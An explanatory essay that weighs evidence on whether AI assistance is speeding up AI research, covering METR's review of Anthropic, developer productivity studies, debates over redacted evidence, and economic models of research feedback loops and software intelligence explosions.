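In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff estimated their productivity uplift at about 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside the company could tell what that meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he interprets the claim using a measure he calls *serial labour acceleration*.

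Anthropic's serial labour acceleration is 4x if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. The speedup would apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The measure is based on how much AI help is worth to the company, so it can't be inflated much by Cadillac tasks, the low-value work that staff do only because AI makes it easy.

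It is also a much more demanding standard than some other meanings of "4x". Quadrupling the staff would help far less than making everyone four times as fast, because more people need more coordination and some steps can't start until others finish. The same problem affects a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also depends on tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. A company also doesn't become ten times as fast just because AI does 90% of the work.

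Greenblatt then calculates the effect of a true 4x speed-up in labour. His model is like the one above, but with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With the same compute, making labour four times as fast makes AI R&D about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

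The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt says a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 is somewhat plausible. Across that range, a true 4x gain would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of 3.7x to 21x.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue for a high labour exponent in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with as much compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress on algorithms should expect a company with a large number of automated researchers to make much more. This gives some support for a high exponent but doesn't settle the question, because losing an input can reduce output even when adding more of it wouldn't increase output. For example, a shoe factory that lost half its left shoes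 would sell half as many pairs, but it wouldn't sell any more pairs if it doubled its left shoes.

Greenblatt doesn't believe the true figure was 4x. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, which in his model makes AI progress only 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's later guess of 2.5x would make it about 1.4 times as fast. These guesses about the same company differ widely, and better internal data could narrow the gap.

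If Greenblatt became convinced that the uplift from AI was truly 4x, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding at an AI company from four years to about 1.3 years. He would do so mostly because such a large uplift would mean models were already much closer to full automation than he had thought, not because he would expect faster progress afterward.

### Poor researchers can be good assistants

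In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka argues that AI companies can speed up research by pairing people with AI, so that researchers find out sooner whether an idea works. He also argues that tests of autonomous research are the wrong place to look for acceleration. Most of the help he has in mind is mundane: turning loose instructions into code, working out what the researcher meant, running experiments, spotting bugs and odd data, and alerting the researcher when a run goes wrong.

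Companies can train models to do this work without new ideas in machine learning. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, and the staff who currently do them work at a keyboard, so a company can record their actions as training data. Teaching a model to recognise good ideas is much harder.

Catching bugs before a run could matter more than coding speed alone. In the data filter example, faster coding saved the engineer less than two days. But if the filter has a bug that she notices only when the results come in, she has to repeat the run, which takes another five days and uses the same amount of compute again. An assistant that catches the bug beforehand therefore eases the shortage of compute as well as the shortage of labour.

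Some evidence supports Paleka's view. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote papers that deserved rejection, but they ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. A researcher who kept them from dropping good ideas early might have got a lot of useful work out of them. Five of Owen's eight participants suggested measuring how much AI tools help researchers, rather than testing agents on their own.

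METR (2026) is also cautious about inferring research speed-ups from its time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. The conversion would require data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. A model that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labour, because its remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

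Amdahl's law implies that the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If interpreting results and choosing the next experiment take a fifth of researchers' time, a laboratory that does the same mix of work can't go more than five times as fast until AI helps with those tasks too.

AI that is weak at research also creates work, because somebody has to check its confident but badly supported results. All four of Owen's participants who discussed reliability worried about having to inspect AI's work. Another participant doubted that automating coding would help much with truly new research, because researchers learn by writing the code themselves which decisions it contains and what to suspect when something goes wrong.

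Paleka gives no measurements, so his argument makes acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it has happened. A poor result on autonomous research suggests a rough limit on how much AI can speed up a laboratory, but that limit may be high, and the result doesn't show how close the laboratory already is to it.

### When programmers got faster

Ordinary software development offers better data on what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests they merged, and the company paid for AI tools without a usage limit. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

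AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain is 1.46x. Developers got about 12% more done when they first adopted the tools, and the gain grew as they used them more. Pull requests also got larger, so people weren't just splitting their work to hit the target. But developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically firm, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

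The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and the company closed the gap mostly by having AI do the checking. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses many defects.

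He and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for the software industry, because this company had generous budgets and many new projects. The figures aren't necessarily an upper bound for AI laboratories, which have stronger internal models and staff who know them well. But AI research can also involve five-day experiments and queues for chips, which a customer-support feature usually doesn't. The reviewer problem is more likely to carry over, because somebody has to check research results. It may be worse in research, because a flawed experiment can produce a believable number.

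In a much larger group, the gains shrink as code gets closer to being a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. App stores also gained new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

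Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because each stage needs human effort to turn code into something larger. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If the same elasticity applied to the researcher in the table, AI that made half her work 12 times as fast would make her 2.1 times as productive. Even a much faster AI could not make her more than about 2.5 times as productive unless it also helped with the other half.

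Kwa thinks the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5. If it were lower, AI would need to have made each hour of coding more than 23 times as productive to explain the company's output, which he finds hard to believe. Both estimates could be right, because Kwa is comparing coding with the rest of a researcher's job rather than one stage of software production with the next.

Counting releases also misses some of the benefit, since a release with three times as many improvements still counts as one. The study doesn't cover internal software, which makes up most of a laboratory's research code. A script for testing a data filter is useful even if one team runs it only once, so a laboratory can skip the packaging and the search for customers that slow down an app. The laboratory still needs chips to run the test and senior researchers to decide whether the filter goes into the next model, and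 neither study measured how much those requirements slow research.

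## Is AI assistance already speeding up AI development?

AI assistance is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of its eleven-week review of the company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because its staff use AI. This is more direct evidence than a count of pull requests or app releases, because METR looked at how good the models were getting. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument.

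### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and records of how much agents spent on them. It also provided figures on training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of training methods over time, as well as internal surveys of how much AI helps each team. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

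METR also depended on Anthropic's help to understand the evidence. Two employees who specialise in measuring research acceleration met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. They probably know more about the subject than an outsider could learn in eleven weeks, but their role gave Anthropic some influence over METR's interpretation. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

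According to thezvi, the scores for Anthropic's newer unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the company made one big jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

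### How METR compared the two periods

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Models soon score near the maximum on any single benchmark, which then stops tracking progress. Developers can extend an index by adding harder tests, as long as enough models have scores on both the old tests and the new ones.

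METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against its date, measured how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025, and divided the second slope by the first. It estimates the ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as it would be if scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19. Scripps News quotes METR's plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

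"Twice as fast" means twice as many points per year on the index. Ten points near the top may not take as much work as ten near the bottom, or matter as much to the model's users. The confidence interval covers statistical noise, but not this uncertainty.

METR's overall judgement, which draws on more than the index, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project had come to accept the estimate, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the opening of METR's report in German.

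Anthropic's public figures had been lower than METR's. The company published an estimate of at least 1.5x with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7x with Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than 2x. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says METR calculated 1.97x from the company's private numbers. That is just under 2x, but METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*.

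Even a company with all the data can be slow to notice that AI development is speeding up. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market filing that it hadn't always recognised past accelerations promptly and might miss one in future.

### One big jump, or a faster pace?

The strongest objection to the 1.9x estimate, according to Rodriguez, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos Preview was trained in a much bigger run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually large run adds another 5. Scores then rise by 15 points that year, so progress looks 1.5 times as fast, but the company will go back to 10 points a year afterwards. When Ord allows for such a jump at Mythos Preview, he gets an acceleration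 of about 1.4x.

The early evidence fitted his interpretation fairly well. In the spring, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend line through its previous models. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about one point above it. If Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, Opus 4.7 might have shown some sign of it, but the two models came out too close together for this to be a good test.

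The size of the jump also depended on the test. pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that on a Microsoft cybersecurity benchmark that models hadn't yet saturated, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted.

Later models should settle whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a lasting change of pace. They should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point if it was a one-off, and keep improving steeply if the pace has changed. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, which favours a lasting change, but these are only a few models from a few months. Ord's estimate of 1.4x is still an acceleration, so his disagreement with METR is about how large it is.

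Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the main part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply from someone who trusts METR, but sceptics can't check the redacted evidence.

### Compared with what?

Anthropic's acceleration is measured against its progress from 2023 to 2025, which METR warns may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other laboratories. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, perhaps by adopting methods they had already shown to work. METR also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less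 than its rivals had.

According to Lorica, the estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. But Rodriguez says that METR tried different statistical methods, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still came out at around 2x. The extremes therefore seem to come from a minority of the analyses, though an acceleration of only 1.1x would be too small to be newsworthy.

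| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| Ord's estimate, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4x |
| Including other laboratories' models | 1.4x |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x to 3x plausible |

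The choice of baseline also matters because the pace of AI progress may itself have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes an April analysis of four measures of AI capability. The researchers fitted several trend lines to each measure, some straight and some bending upwards, and compared how well they predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers traced to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

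Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period, so progress near the end of that period may have been faster than its average. A comparison with 2025 alone might show a smaller change. A better method, like the one behind reasoning models, can also speed up AI progress whether or not AI helped to find it.

The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train models on. METR lists this among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. The gains may also be uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have consistently scored higher on software, and lower on mathematics, than their general level would predict, although the mathematics gap has narrowed in the most recent models. If Anthropic has been fixing a neglected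 weakness in mathematics, some of its recent progress could be easier than it looks.

METR thinks the index could also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores haven't sped up much even though AI has recently been tackling problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Because the index might either miss or exaggerate progress on hard, open-ended problems, comparisons between subjects are unreliable, and the acceleration on messy research work remains largely unmeasured.

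Outsiders can check some of this. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to do so using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, came away convinced.

### Why METR credits AI

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes, starting with training compute.

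Growth in computing power could explain a doubling of the pace only if compute had started growing faster than before. Anthropic uses more compute to train its models than it did two years ago, and this surely makes them better, but compute was also growing during the earlier period. If it triples every year and scores rise steadily, another tripling explains another year of the same steady rise. METR, which had the company's figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

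The acceleration is more surprising because research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a company has to keep adding resources just to maintain its pace. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would probably require a marked increase in some other input. Rapid hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could each have caused the acceleration, and METR thinks such factors may have played a large role in late 2025. But according to Rodriguez, they don't explain why the faster pace has lasted.

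AI assistance could explain a lasting change, since the models that staff use keep getting better. Interviews and surveys provided some direct support for this explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had come up "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". METR also heard that most of the speed-up came from AI helping people, not from AI working alone. Paleka described the same mechanism, in which researchers stay in charge but find out sooner whether an idea works.

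The timing of the acceleration also supports AI as the cause, but less than it seems to. The acceleration started around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code on its own for hours at a time, and Rodriguez treats this as evidence that AI caused it. But a model that Anthropic finished in late 2025 reflects research from the months before, when staff had only older assistants. METR itself thinks that other causes mattered a lot at the start. If they did, we can't learn much about AI's effect from the October timing, and the case for 80% depends mostly on what happened later in 2026.

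Ruling out other causes is also a risky way to make an estimate, because a team can overlook a cause, or several small changes can add up to a big one. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to other factors in Anthropic's research progress, and it considers the 80% very uncertain.

If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This estimate treats the help that staff got from AI before October 2025 as negligible, which isn't quite right.

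In Greenblatt's model, AI would need to make staff about 3.5x faster (the "serial labour acceleration") to speed up overall progress by 1.7x. That is well above Kwa's guess of 2.5x for the spring and far below the 12x that staff report for themselves. Since AI models improved a lot between spring and October, 3.5x isn't absurd, but the exponents in Greenblatt's model are guesses, and progress in that model isn't the same as points on the AECI.

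The finding surprised people who had thought about this for years. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and has since said that he was seriously wrong. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. But people who changed their minds after reading METR's report don't provide new evidence for it.

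### Could it be other computing power?

Some of the sceptics work for Anthropic's competitors, though none spoke for their employer. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, sets out his objections in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and summarises those of David Holtz, also at OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Between them, Holtz and Krier argued that the published study lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on compute seemed to be driving Anthropic's progress and was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

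Ball argues that inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, matters as well as training compute. Anthropic uses it for coding, experiment design, data generation and analysis, and every frontier laboratory has increased it enormously since METR's baseline period. A company's training compute could therefore grow at a steady rate while the company uses much more computing power for research.

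Ball makes a good point, but inference compute isn't really a rival explanation, because it speeds up research by running AI agents. An acceleration that comes from buying more agent time still comes from using AI. METR also had data on how much Anthropic spent on its agents. Ball's argument does change the forecast. Gains from cleverer assistants are cheap to keep, but if staff get more done because the company runs ten times as many assistants, it has to keep paying for them, and further gains will need even more money.

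Experiment compute is a better rival explanation, since more of it speeds up research even without AI. If Anthropic's supply of machines for experiments started growing faster in late 2025, some of the acceleration would come from a bigger budget, and METR's main claim about training compute doesn't rule this out. Anthropic certainly has money for computing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. But commitments for future years can't have sped up research in 2026, and a proper test of the objection would require the actual history of experiment compute.

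Ball also suspects that people usually specify the "well-specified tasks" on which Claude is improving, and he sees almost no evidence of AI developing its successors autonomously. METR doesn't claim otherwise. Its finding is about how fast the models improve, and a company can double that rate while people still choose every goal.

### The missing evidence

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages and submitted it to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where they depended on material Anthropic had removed. The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

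Readers would find the evidence hard to interpret even with the full text. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post on the day the report came out, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and worsen the risks METR worries about. He also says the information is commercially sensitive. He thinks Anthropic made the right call, though the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

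The roadmap argument is reasonable for some of the material, since a detailed account of which training methods AI had improved, and how, could well help a competitor. The argument is less convincing for evidence such as an estimate of how much of the speed-up came from hiring. Commercial sensitivity covers almost anything a company would rather not publish, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence is dangerous and how much is only commercially valuable. One alternative is to show the full report to a smaller audience. thezvi suggests that Congress ask to see it, with a subpoena if necessary.

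Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it mixed incentives. Investors might like to hear that its researchers are getting dramatically faster. But a doubling of progress would require the stronger safeguards the company has promised, and might invite regulation. It isn't obvious which way these incentives would bias what Anthropic showed METR or what it removed.

McCandlish broadly agrees with METR. He says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it's hard to say exactly how much. In the same post, he promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Figures for the growth of experiment compute, or a breakdown of the 80%, would do more to answer Ball and Ord than another estimate of the total.

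### What staff and code counts add

If AI doubles the pace of a company's research, its researchers should notice, and Anthropic's staff say they do. In October they estimated a 12-fold productivity gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls, and METR thought people had put little effort into their answers. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

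A more careful survey gives much lower estimates. METR (2026) asked respondents about both the speed of their work, which Cadillac tasks can inflate, and its value. The median answers were that AI had made respondents 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

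The respondents may still be too optimistic, and METR gives some tentative reasons to think so, including lower estimates from its own staff. The survey also didn't cover Anthropic's internal models in October. But if the ratio between speed and value is similar for those models, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean perhaps a 6- to 8-fold gain in value, which is still more than Greenblatt's model would require.

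Measures of code output have grown even faster than staff estimates. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, up from 80% in May. Mint reports that in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The second-quarter figure was 8 times, but Anthropic compared that with 2021–2024 and counted all contributors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

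Kwa's method worked well for the 8-fold increase because the answer hardly depended on how easily coding can replace other work, but it doesn't work well for a 45-fold increase. If coding took up half of researchers' time and the new code was as useful per line as the old, his formula gives an uplift of about 3.7x at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 6.7x at 1, and 12x at 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to make each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is very hard to believe.

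More likely, the new code is worth much less per line, and the value of each line was already the weak point in Kwa's estimate. A commenter on Kwa's note described something similar in product development. Coding agents let the team test more ideas for less money, but the team found good ideas about as often as before. Anthropic's code output is evidence that staff are using AI on an enormous scale, but it has become close to useless as a measure of research progress.

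### When developers were wrong about their own speed

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 that gave it reason to distrust what people say about their productivity. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the results.

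The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards thought the saving had been 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%. METR checked twenty possible reasons for the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools, and thought the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause of the result.

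The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations behind the models at Anthropic in October 2026. In its February progress report, METR (2026) presented newer data on how AI accelerates software developers. The trial is still relevant because it shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. If skilled developers could mistake a slowdown for a speed-up, staff at Anthropic could easily mistake a gain of 3x for one of 12x.

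A trial like this would be hard to repeat inside a frontier laboratory, where few researchers would agree to give up AI for half of their work. It would also miss company-wide effects, such as queues for chips. That leaves comparisons over time, which can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth sped up only because Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

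METR avoids this problem by following a single company, so its result applies only to Anthropic. OpenAI's figures on how many workdays its agents put in, or how often they succeed at researchers' tasks, measure how much work AI does there. They don't show whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than before, or how much of any change comes from AI. To find that out, someone would need access to OpenAI's unreleased models and its compute and staffing records, similar to the access METR had at Anthropic.

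## Can progress feed on itself before AI research is fully automated?

Even if Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as they used to, the pace won't necessarily keep rising. AI tools may have given research a one-time speedup, after which progress continues at a faster but steady pace. Or each new model may speed up research further, so that the next one arrives even sooner.

Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop each generation of its models. If better tools double its speed once, later generations take six months each. In a feedback loop, the tools improve with every generation. If each generation takes 20% less time than the one before, the laboratory needs 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and the eleventh generation takes less than six weeks. With only a few generations of data, it would be hard to tell a one-time speed-up from a feedback loop.

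Taken literally, this loop would let a laboratory finish infinitely many generations within five years. That is impossible, so something must eventually slow it down. The practical questions are whether such a loop can start while people still do some of the research, and how far it could go before hitting a limit.

### How much harder the next improvement is

Full automation is the simplest case, and it would probably begin with a large one-time jump in research labor. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. They divided the amount of text its chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on research tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, the result is equivalent to 2 million to 200 million people, compared with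 the thousands that frontier companies employ.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the *returns to research effort*, or r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is roughly how much a laboratory can get out of a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the laboratory doubles its software efficiency, it can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder because the easy ideas have been used. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time as the last one. If r is 2, it takes only about 1.4 times as much effort and about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much effort and twice as long. So after full automation, and with no other bottleneck, progress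 speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Economists usually write this with a formula that Charles Jones developed for technological progress in whole economies:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and r is λ divided by β. The examples above set λ at 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of the work.

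### A loop with people in it

To extend the model to partial automation, suppose that research effort combines AI labour and human labour:

research effort = (AI labour)^φ × (human labour)^(1−φ)

If φ (phi) is 0.5, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only about 41%, because the number of people hasn't changed. AI's improvements to software therefore add less to the next round of research, and progress accelerates only if r × φ is greater than 1. The table shows the effect when r is 1.5. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real laboratory.

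| φ | r × φ | Time for each doubling of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0 | 59% longer than the last |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 12% longer |
| 0.67 | 1 | The same |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9% shorter |
| 1 (full automation) | 1.5 | 21% shorter |

In this example, progress can accelerate by itself while people still do an important part of the work. AI also helps a lot below the threshold. At a φ of 0.5, progress slows much less than it would without AI, and a laboratory that keeps hiring people and buying chips could easily offset the remaining slowdown. If r is below 1, though, no amount of automation produces a lasting acceleration in this model.

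φ may also fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI and human labour, but human tasks may be harder to replace than that. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and φ starts at 0.8, so r × φ starts at 1.2. Once AI labour has doubled, φ is down to 0.67 and the acceleration stops. Once it has quadrupled, φ is 0.5 and progress is slowing. The laboratory now has far more AI labour than its people can direct and check, which is the problem that Amdahl's law describes.

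New models can raise φ again by taking over tasks that people used to do. A partial loop can therefore keep going if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but it may stall if there is one important task that AI still can't do for a few years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to produce "growth spurts" for a similar reason. Suppose half the computing power in a training run goes on a step that AI is good at optimising, and half on a step that AI can't improve. Making the first step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount. Another tenfold gain only cuts it to 50.5%. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

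AI's best-documented research skill so far is speeding up code, where gains often hit a ceiling. This kind of work could therefore produce a real but short burst of rapid progress.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It compares how fast each field's software improved with how fast its number of published papers grew, using papers as a rough measure of research effort. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

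Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that contributed heavily to residual connections, a technique language models commonly use. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r from data on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also benefits from research elsewhere, much of it in universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that effort would raise the estimate.

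Chan and colleagues averaged the parameters behind the three paper-based estimates to project progress after full automation. If r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

This timing depends on the average λ estimate of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers often duplicate each other's work, so λ is more likely to be below 1. With the same r, their method gives nearly two years for the tenfold increase if λ is 1, and more than three and a half years if λ is 0.5. A laboratory could therefore have an r high enough for a feedback loop and still accelerate slowly enough for people to notice.

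The estimates of r may also be too high. They come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and some software improvements, including the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the progress counted as better software therefore depended on more compute. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

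Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion to Chan and colleagues in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson also coauthored the Chan paper, and Ho and Whitfill took their paper-counting method from earlier work, so this isn't independent support. Most of the evidence on r comes from a handful of people using similar data.

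Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In an August 2025 forecasting exercise that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The two results are compatible because Forethought assumes that AI has already automated AI research.

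### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds on itself at today's level of automation. They ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to add to a laboratory's research effort for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute.

Their calculation starts from an r of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

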